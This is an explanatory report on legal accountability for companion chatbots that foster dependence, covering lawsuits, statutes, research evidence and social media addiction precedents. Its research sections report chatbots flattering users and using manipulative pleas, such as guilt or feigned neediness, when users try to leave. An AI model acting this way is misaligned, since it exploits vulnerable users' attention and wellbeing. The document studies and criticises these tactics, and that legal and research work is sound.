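# Legal accountability for companion chatbots that foster dependence in vulnerable users

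## What is a companion chatbot, and what does legal accountability mean here?

Companion chatbots are AI systems that hold long, personal conversations, much as a friend or partner might. The most popular have tens of millions of users. Some users become dependent on the chatbot or withdraw from other people, and some families blame a chatbot for a death. Since 2024, parents and American state governments have sued the makers, and legislators have started to write statutes for these products. Most older law developed to address other problems, such as faulty machines and false advertising, so it is often unclear whether it applies to a conversation that slowly deepens a person's dependence.

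An invented case, based on the kinds of facts that recur in complaints, illustrates the difficulty. Dana is fifteen and has just changed schools. She starts using a chatbot for chemistry homework, and two months later she is talking to it for four hours a night, mostly about herself. She has given it a name. When she types that she ought to go to bed, the reply usually contains another question. She drops choir, stops answering two old friends and sleeps badly. Her father let her have the app because the company said on its website that it was safe for teenagers. Nobody has died, and no doctor has diagnosed anything.

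A lawyer would split this story into separate questions. Did the company take reasonable care? Would a different design have let Dana stop sooner? Did the website mislead her father? Do the rules on online services for children cover a chatbot? Does a statute about companion chatbots cover one that the company sells for homework? Has Dana suffered the kind of injury for which a court awards money? Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, the state might be able to sue over the sentence on the website even if Dana could recover nothing.

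### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

A companion chatbot is an AI system that sustains a human-like personal relationship with a user over many conversations, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) gives Replika and Character.AI as examples of platforms built explicitly for social companionship. A Replika user picks an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, and the app carries memories from one conversation to the next. Character.AI offers a huge number of characters, many made by other users. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists among them celebrities, children's cartoon figures, and characters that present themselves as therapists and doctors.

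Dana's chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, sold for many tasks, like ChatGPT or Gemini. People also use these assistants as companions. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users and interviewed 30 people. It found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. The study recruited only people who spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, so its sample can't show how common this is, but in earlier studies it cites, around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a companion. People don't always set out to find a companion. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, 46.8% of those who had not picked companionship as their main use still described the chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

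The underlying software doesn't determine whether a chatbot is a companion either. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, and a companion differs in its relational purpose and the configuration that serves it. A legal rule based on how the company markets the product won't protect Dana. Basing the rule on how the product behaves in conversation might protect her, but it could also cover a great many chatbots that hardly anyone thinks of as companions.

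### Dependence, isolation and injury

Emotional dependence is a strong need for the chatbot that the user struggles to control and that harms other parts of life. A strong need alone is ordinary. Many dog owners, for example, could say the same of their dog as this questionnaire item in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) does of AI: "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use more clinical criteria, which are intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of mind such as self-deception. They cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is about a million people, based on the roughly 700 million weekly users that the report's other figures imply.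 Heightened attachment is a looser category than dependence, so the number of dependent users could be much smaller.

Isolation is withdrawal from other people, as when Dana stops answering her friends. Researchers also use the word to describe a chatbot's replies. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of how chatbots respond to users who seek companionship, counts a reply as isolating if it presents the chatbot as a better alternative to human company. A plaintiff would want evidence of both the withdrawal and the replies, because a teenager can lose touch with friends for many reasons, and the replies are something the maker could have changed.

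A vulnerable user is someone whom the product can harm more easily because of age, mental illness, loneliness or crisis. Dana is vulnerable on two of these grounds. In court, a user's vulnerability helps the plaintiff because it makes harm easier to foresee, but the defendant can also argue that the vulnerability, rather than the product, caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use of AI, so the heaviest users may have been the unhappiest people before they started using it.

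Dependence is also distinct from the injuries that may follow it, such as self-harm, a psychotic episode or suicide. The best-known suits concern deaths. American courts have traditionally been more comfortable with claims for bodily harm than with claims for emotional harm alone, partly because emotional harm is hard to verify and partly because it is so common. If Dana had hurt herself, her lawyers could show a recognisable injury, though its cause would be hard to prove. As things stand, they can show only lost sleep, lost friendships and a habit she can't break. A diagnosis and medical bills might help, but the case would still be difficult.

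### Four routes to accountability

Legal accountability means that someone has the authority to make a company pay, change its product, or both. There are four main routes to it.

**Private injury suits.** The injured person sues, or a parent or the estate does so on that person's behalf. The usual remedy is damages, meaning money to make up for the harm, with extra punitive damages in the worst cases. Dana's family would probably plead several theories at once:

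- *Negligence* is carelessness that causes harm. The family must show that the company owed Dana a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this caused her injury.
- *Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. It belongs to product liability, the law that makes a seller pay for injury caused by a defective product, and the argument moves from the company's conduct to the condition of the product.
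- A *design defect* is a danger in the product's plan that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. For Dana the alternative might be a chatbot that ends the conversation when a child says goodnight.
- *Failure to warn* means not telling users of a risk that the maker knew or should have known. Her father would say that he'd have kept the app off her phone if the company had told him about dependence.

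Each theory requires proof of causation. Strict liability first requires that the chatbot count as a product, and courts have long hesitated to call software a product.

**Consumer-protection suits by officials.** In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. The state has to show, for example, that the company called an unsafe product safe, but it generally doesn't have to prove that a particular child was harmed. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, seeks a permanent injunction (a court order to stop the unlawful practices), $2,000 for each wilful violation, and disgorgement (handing over the gains). The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counts violations, since ten thousand of them would come to $20 million. The penalties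 ordinarily go to the state, so Dana might receive none of the money.

States can also combine consumer-protection law with injury law in one suit. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes consumer-protection, negligence and strict liability claims, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

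Dependence tends to be a secondary issue in these cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints that eight attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026, and identifies unfounded claims of safety as the primary charge. The states cite the models' sycophancy (a habit of agreeing with and flattering the user) and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to build dependence. But a state could win on the safety claims without a court deciding whether fostering dependence is unlawful. The remedies may also leave dependence unaddressed. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists five remedies Florida seeks, including limits on collecting minors' data and an end to misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, but none that mentions dependence.

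**General rules on online design** include American state laws on addictive feeds, the broader online-safety regimes of the European Union and Britain, and age-appropriate design codes, which require online services to design for the interests of the children likely to use them. A regulator usually enforces these rules, or an attorney general in the American states. The regulator must show that the rule covers the service and that the design falls short of it, but no injured child has to come forward. It can typically order changes and impose fines. Dana's complaint is about design, but these rules may not cover it because their drafters mostly had social media in mind, with its feeds and strangers, and Dana has been alone with a chatbot.

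**Laws written for companion chatbots** list the maker's duties, so a case can be as simple as showing that the company skipped one. New York's law requires makers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, repeat the notice every three hours and have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Kentucky Becomes First State to Prosecute AI Chatbot*. California's statute adds a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves. But a company can meet its duties under these laws without reducing users' dependence. If Dana talked to her chatbot for four hours one night, she would see one repeat notice, at the three-hour mark, telling her that it is an AI, which she already knows.

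### What each stage of a lawsuit decides

Readers can easily make too much of news reports about these cases, because most of what happens in an American civil suit happens before anyone has proved anything. The plaintiff first files a complaint, which is a list of accusations. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge decides that motion by assuming the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considering only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

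Surviving a motion to dismiss does not prove any of a plaintiff's factual claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide pursue a design-defect claim against Character.AI. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. This was an important ruling on a legal question, but it came from one trial judge, and other courts may follow or ignore it. It did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

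Discovery comes next, in which each side must give documents and testimony to the other. Plaintiffs often want this stage most, since internal messages may show what a company knew about dependence and when. Either side can then ask the judge to rule without a trial if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. At trial, the plaintiff ordinarily has to persuade the jury that the claims are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal case.

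Few civil cases get that far, because most that survive end in a settlement, an agreement to stop the suit, usually in return for payment. A settlement decides no question of law, so it sets no precedent for the next family. The company typically admits nothing, and the terms are often secret. A large payment may reflect the strength of the case, but it may also reflect the company's wish to avoid discovery, bad publicity or a sympathetic jury. Settlements with attorneys general, however, are usually public and often include promises about future conduct that a court can enforce.

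When many people bring similar claims, courts may group them and pick a few for bellwether trials, which show how the others may go. The verdict binds only the parties to that trial. It mainly affects settlement talks, because both sides see how a jury judged the evidence and revise what they think the remaining cases are worth. Bernard and Hendrix report that California's courts have already consolidated many of the private chatbot suits against OpenAI in one coordinated proceeding.

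A plaintiff who wins damages still has to collect them. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 is the American procedure for reorganising or selling an indebted company under court supervision. A filing ordinarily halts private suits against the company and leaves the plaintiffs to share its available assets with other creditors. Governments may continue to seek orders that protect the public, but they can't simply collect money judgments. The winning bid for the consumer platform was a little over $32 million, with another $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain legal claims, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

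The sale also shows why a court order is more reliable than a company's promise. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, and its chief executive said the new owner was committed to its safety standards. But forty attorneys general had already told the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse the restrictions, since nothing required the company to keep them. The Kentucky Attorney General had asked for an injunction that would also bind the company's "successors" and "assigns". Bankruptcy buyers generally try to take the assets free of the seller's old liabilities, however, and whether such an injunction would bind a buyer is a separate legal question.

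## How can a chatbot foster dependence, and how strong is the evidence of harm?

Whichever legal route they take, plaintiffs usually have to argue that something in the product made the user dependent and that the dependence did harm. Researchers can describe in some detail how chatbots foster dependence, but the harm is much harder to establish. Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness in the short run, but heavy users tend to be worse off. The studies so far can't separate the chatbot's effects on those users from problems they already had.

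### How a conversation can build dependence

The origin of each mechanism matters in court. A company will struggle to deny responsibility for a feature its staff chose and built. It can more plausibly argue that it never intended a side effect of training, or that the user wrote the persona. Those defences are limited, because leaving a side effect in place after noticing it is also a choice.

A chatbot can foster dependence by being constantly available. It replies at two in the morning, and it answers the hundredth message as readily as the first. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked or made it part of their bedtime. A friend eventually has to sleep, but a chatbot conversation continues until the user stops it, unless the company adds a limit or a break.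 Companies don't have to design constant availability to hook users, because it comes with running software on a server, but leaving out limits and breaks is a design decision.

The company deliberately builds the chatbot to store details from past chats and bring them into later ones, though users often add to this memory by supplying a backstory. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a study of Reddit posts, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue that memory lets users feel they share a history with the chatbot. A forgotten detail or a change of model can then feel like trouble in a relationship. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. ChatGPT users in a similar survey ranked the assistant below every human relationship,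 so findings about Replika may not apply to someone like Dana.

Flattery and agreement are mostly by-products of training. A developer typically shows people pairs of replies and asks which they prefer, trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly on that model. People often prefer the reply that takes their side, so the process rewards agreement along with helpfulness, even if the developer never intended it to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) attributes chatbots' sycophancy to this kind of training. There is a little evidence that sycophancy matters for dependence. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 and asked how far various design features influenced their use. The 74 who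 called themselves dependent gave the chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings a median score of 4 out of 5, against 3 for everyone else. This is a correlation in self-reports, and dependent users might notice the validation more.

Chatbots simulate feelings for several reasons. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often say they miss each other, so they can produce similar statements without special instructions. Companies also write personas that express more feeling, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI. De Freitas argues that a chatbot's expressions of need appeal to users' sense of responsibility rather than their wish for comfort, because leaving someone who seems to need them feels unkind. This is still largely a hypothesis, and De Freitas sets out predictions that could test it. However, Namvarpour and colleagues found users who felt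 guilt or obligation towards a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial.

The evidence is thinnest for unprompted messages, such as a notification that a character is waiting for a reply. These messages are plainly deliberate, since someone has to build and schedule them, though users can generally switch them off. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists notifications among the features that earlier researchers thought might encourage addictive use. That is a reason to test their effect in an experiment, and a plaintiff would want the results of such a test.

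### Pleas to stay

Researchers have looked much more closely at what companion chatbots do when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or described it physically holding the user back. Some pressed the user to answer a question, which resembles what happens when Dana says she ought to go to bed.

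The rate varied widely, from 59% at PolyBuzz and 57% at Talkie to 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. This variation is probably more useful to a plaintiff than the average, because it suggests that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. A defendant would answer that Flourish is a different kind of product, run by a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time.

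We can't tell from the audit whether anyone intended the pleas. De Freitas and colleagues treat them as default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges, but a default can come from romantic fiction in the training data as well as from a manager's instructions. Intent is clearer in Character.AI's account-deletion screen. Shen and colleagues quote the 2025 wording, which warned departing users that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". Someone at the company presumably approved this text, since it was part of the app's own interface.

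To test whether a chatbot's pleas keep users from leaving, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants were randomly assigned to receive either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the neutral goodbye, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the reply hinted that the companion had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A needy reply, in which the companion claimed to exist solely for the user, kept them for 42 seconds. All five tactics significantly increased engagement, and the random assignment makes this good evidence that the tactics caused the increase.

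However, this evidence concerns only a minute or so of extra use. Curiosity and anger accounted for the extra engagement, rather than enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a plea, three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave. The researchers had expected guilt to play little part between strangers, and it might matter more to Dana after two months. But in a further experiment, these tactics made people more inclined to quit the app. A plea that prolongs one conversation could therefore reduce use over a year, and the experiments were too short to tell.

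### Relief from loneliness

Some of the best evidence in favor of companions also comes from De Freitas, who had earlier found with other colleagues that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. In one study, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The relief recurred through the week but did not build up from one session to the next. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how chatbots respond to attachment, cites two newer papers that also found reductions in loneliness similar to those from human contact.

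Other results point to benefits beyond a brief lift in mood. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than those without it. In a survey of American teenagers, 18% said they used companions to practise social interactions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also argues that users may benefit from rehearsing difficult conversations with a chatbot, and that it may give steady support to someone with depression or anxiety. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to keep them from suicide. Nobody can check what those users would otherwise have done, but if even a few of them are right, a rule that removed the product altogether would do serious harm.

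It isn't settled whether chatbots relieve loneliness as well as human company does. De Freitas also reports a study in which texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. But participants had met their peer briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

None of this rules out dependence. If the relief a chatbot provides wears off by the next day, users have a good reason to come back, which may be harmless for most people but may make a few dependent.

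### Trials and year-long studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported the best-known trial of longer use, which came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

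The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported some differences between the groups, but in the revised paper no assigned condition had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version of it they had. Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot but decided for themselves how long to talk. The result therefore does not establish that heavy use does harm, since someone having a bad month may well talk for longer.

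The null result doesn't show that the chatbots are harmless either. The trial had nine groups of roughly 109 people each, so it could have missed small effects, and four weeks is a short time for a friendship to lapse. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether participants would have done better without one.

Surveys can follow people for longer but lack random assignment. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the only clear result was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Dunn told the Association for Psychological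 Science, for *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. The word "potentially" is warranted because the result depends on which questionnaire the researchers use.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed adult users of Character.AI for about a year. Heavier use at the start predicted lower well-being at the end only indirectly, through heavier use later. This link was tiny. A user one standard deviation above average in early use would end up two or three hundredths of a standard deviation lower in well-being than an average user.

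Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots crowd out time with other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and this accounted for most of the link between later use and lower well-being. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the follow-up survey, which also measured later use, so it is unclear whether chatting reduced users' time with friends or seeing less of their friends led them to chat more.

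The sample also shrank from 1,182 people to 439, mostly because participants left the survey platform. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the heaviest early users, who matter most to a study of dependence, were less likely to return to the survey. Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

Averages may also hide a badly affected minority. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes another study from the same laboratory, in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This finding is consistent with the law's concern for vulnerable users, but a simpler explanation could be that isolated people who need support are unhappy with or without a chatbot.

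### What users write and what their chats contain

By OpenAI's own estimate, 0.15% of weekly users, or about a million people, show signs of heightened attachment. But signs of attachment in one week don't establish that a user's life got worse.

Transcripts give more direct evidence on that question. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for behaviours that can indicate emotional overreliance, such as trouble disengaging or handing important judgments to the chatbot. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm to the user or the user's relationships appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%), so lawyers have reason to be wary of treating signs of reliance as injuries. The figures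 can't be projected onto all users, because only some of the people the original researchers surveyed agreed to share their chats, and those with the most painful ones may have refused. Transcripts also miss harm that the user never mentioned to the chatbot.

Reddit provides far more material, but it is weaker evidence. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases its findings on 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions, extracted from 248,830 posts in seven communities. The researchers grouped the companions by role and looked for signs of addiction in what users wrote. Romantic partners were associated with strong attachment and with using the chatbot to change one's mood. Disruption of daily life was more common with companions in the role of a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). If that pattern is real, a law aimed at artificial girlfriends and boyfriends would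 miss some of the problem. But 62% of the posts came from the Replika community, and the researchers took only popular posts from the much larger Character.AI community. Popular posts may overrepresent addiction, because dramatic accounts of it may attract more votes than accounts of moderate use.

The evidence on teenagers has similar limits. Namvarpour and colleagues narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 communities to 3,930, from which they took 17,053 quotations. These describe comfort, a place to explore one's identity and practice for real relationships, as well as emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and trouble at school. The researchers used a language model to estimate from the text whether each poster was likely to be between 13 and 17, and nobody verified the ages. They also searched for terms related to attachment and overuse, and set the model to prioritize passages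 about dependence and distress. This is a sensible way to learn how teenagers experience dependence, but it can't show how common dependence is among them.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other called r/ChatbotAddiction. Difficulty with self-control was the most common theme, but the selection problem is extreme here because a forum about chatbot addiction is likely to attract people who have that difficulty.

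These accounts could still help show in court that dependence was foreseeable, since a company that reads its own users' forums would find it hard to claim otherwise. But population studies alone can't prove that the product made a particular user dependent.

### The dispute over addiction

Several of these papers use the word "addiction", but other researchers object to it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot addiction has no agreed definition. The closest official diagnosis is gaming disorder, which is in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It requires impaired control over gaming, rising priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite harm, typically over 12 months. Most chatbot studies haven't tested for criteria this strict.

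Many of them instead use six signs proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation, changing one's mood through the activity, needing more of it, distress without it, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the most common sign for romantic companions was changing one's mood, at 38%. People also go running or listen to music to change their mood, so this sign is weaker evidence of a problem than conflict or relapse.

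Critics say that researchers have shown too little impairment to justify the label, and that it risks treating ordinary habits as illnesses. Milton and colleagues found that young adults who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly meant that they used chatbots constantly, to save effort and hand over tasks, and feared losing their own abilities. Their median answer on using chatbots to manage feelings was only 2 out of 5. A survey that asks people whether they are dependent on AI may therefore count many students who feel unable to write an essay without it.

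Shen and colleagues defend the term with 334 Reddit entries from 14 communities. They sort the cases into escapist role-play, attachment to a companion and endless questioning for information. They describe users who tried to stop and relapsed, or whose use conflicted with the rest of their lives. If even some of the posts are honest, some users do suffer real impairment, which critics have doubted. It remains unclear how common such cases are and whether they form a distinct disorder.

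A legal claim about emotional dependence doesn't have to call it addiction, because a court can examine loss of control and damage to the rest of a user's life without a new diagnosis. Dana's lawyers would do better to document the four hours a night, the lost sleep and any failed attempts to stop. If they describe her as an addict, the defence can call an expert to testify that no such condition exists.

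## What did the lawsuits over addictive social media establish?

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for the design of platforms that a young woman had used compulsively since childhood. It was the first US social media addiction case to reach a jury. In August, Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. So trial judges will let juries hear claims about addictive design, and juries may accept them. But the law isn't settled, because the companies have appealed the verdict and the settlement sets no precedent. The verdict and settlement also concern platforms that mostly show users what other people have posted, whereas Dana's chatbot composes its own replies.

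### Suing over features instead of posts

Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply, used to end many suits against social media companies early. If a girl developed an eating disorder after seeing thousands of posts about dieting, her family generally couldn't hold the platform responsible, because other users had written the posts. Plaintiffs' lawyers responded by suing over features the companies had built themselves, mainly infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay (the next video starts unless the user stops it) and notifications that draw users back.

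This approach goes back to *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and the app rewarded users for sharing. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash argued that these features encouraged reckless driving. According to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, the court held that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was independent of its role in publishing other people's content. The parents could pursue their claim, but they still had to prove it.

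*Lemmon* was a relatively easy case, because a filter that rewards speeding is dangerous whatever else is on the app. Infinite scroll, by contrast, does nothing without posts to scroll through, and the alleged harm is to a child's mental health over several years. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court nevertheless decided that a jury could consider whether such features cause harm independently of what the user sees. In her view, a company isn't automatically protected because a feature helps communicate information. LexBlog quotes a passage from the case that distinguishes endless scroll from a publisher's choices about what to compile, because the alleged harm came from how the plaintiff interacted with the platform.

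### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M. She told the jury she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, and that her addiction had worsened her mental health problems. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes about a month of argument and evidence, including testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

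Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had watched Shorts, its short vertical videos, for an average of about a minute a day. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because Shorts only launched in 2020, when she was about 14, and her case also concerned autoplay on ordinary videos. Both companies pointed to their safety tools.

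K.G.M. had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but she didn't have to prove that the platforms were the only cause, or even the main one. A critical analysis of the case by the think tank AEI quotes jury instructions that allowed liability only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platforms' design or operation. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos.

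After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It also found that they knew, or should have known, that their platforms were likely to be dangerous to minors, and that they failed to give adequate warning. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions, after finding malice, oppression or fraud.

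The verdict rested on negligence and failure to warn, so it didn't establish that Instagram is a defective product under strict liability. Those grounds may help plaintiffs in chatbot cases, who can argue that a company was careless even if a court refuses to call its chatbot a product.

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm that represents K.G.M., quotes similar findings on warnings and punitive damages. However, a judge deciding such motions doesn't retry the case, so Kuhl could find the evidence sufficient for the verdict without being certain that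 the jury was right.

*YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube followed within a week. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman lists several possible grounds for appeal. Product liability law developed for physical products and physical injuries, K.G.M.'s earlier trauma complicates the proof of causation, and the companies can invoke Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of editorial choices. The Section 230 and First Amendment arguments are probably the most dangerous for plaintiffs in general, because appeals courts tend to defer to juries on facts but decide legal questions for themselves. A ruling that Section 230 covers these features could end many other cases.

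Six million dollars is trivial for Meta and Google, but more than 2,000 similar suits are pending. If each were worth as much as K.G.M.'s, which is unlikely, the total would exceed $12 billion. The companies have reason to avoid more verdicts. Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles bellwether trial during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

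### Can a court separate design from content?

Many critics of the verdict think its central distinction is false. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even if it had the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026), Goldman similarly argues that if users are addicted to anything, it is other people's content, so Section 230 should apply.

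The paint example shows that addiction requires interesting posts, but features such as autoplay could still contribute to it. A better test would keep the posts the same and turn off autoplay. If people then watched less, autoplay would have its own effect, and a court could ask whether that effect was large enough to injure someone.

This reply is weaker for recommendation algorithms, which K.G.M. also blamed. These algorithms hold a teenager's attention by choosing which posts to show, so changing them changes what the teenager sees. The R Street Institute, which favors limited regulation, warns that companies facing liability for recommendations might remove controversial but lawful speech. The jury's finding covered the platforms' "design or operation" without specifying how much of the harm came from recommendations and how much from autoplay or scrolling. An appeals court might accept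 the theory for some features and reject it for others.

R Street Institute would still allow claims if the plaintiff could name the feature at fault, show that the company could have foreseen the danger and taken a sensible step against it, and prove that its failure to do so led to the injury. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* also argues that governments can regulate platform design while protecting speech. These positions are closer to K.G.M.'s than they might seem from the argument over the verdict, since her lawyers did name particular features. The disagreement is mostly over which features count as design and how strictly courts should require proof.

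### New Mexico and the school districts

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had brought the consumer-protection case, accusing Meta of endangering children.

In a second stage, a judge without a jury considered public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as its health or safety. In August, the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million abatement fund to reduce the harm to young people. EPIC puts the combined judgment at nearly $1 billion. The order is a useful precedent for officials even outside New Mexico, though no other state's courts have to follow it. It directs money towards repairing harm among children who never sued, which an ordinary award of damages can't do.

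Brown (2026), in *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict*, argues that states are using child protection as a pretext for taking companies' money, and that the changes they demand will compromise everyone's speech and privacy. The privacy objection has some force. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, New Mexico also asked for effective age verification and a ban on minors sending encrypted messages. Age verification can require adults to prove their age, and encryption hides children's messages from strangers as well as investigators. But this is an objection to particular remedies, and a court could award money or order Meta to stop making misleading claims without granting either request.

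School districts have also sued, arguing that the platforms' effects on pupils have cost them money. Hundreds of their claims, along with claims by individuals, are before one federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Breathitt County in Kentucky was the first district chosen for a bellwether trial. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with it in May, before the trial scheduled for June, so no jury considered whether a school can recover these costs. The next federal bellwether is due in February 2027, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026).

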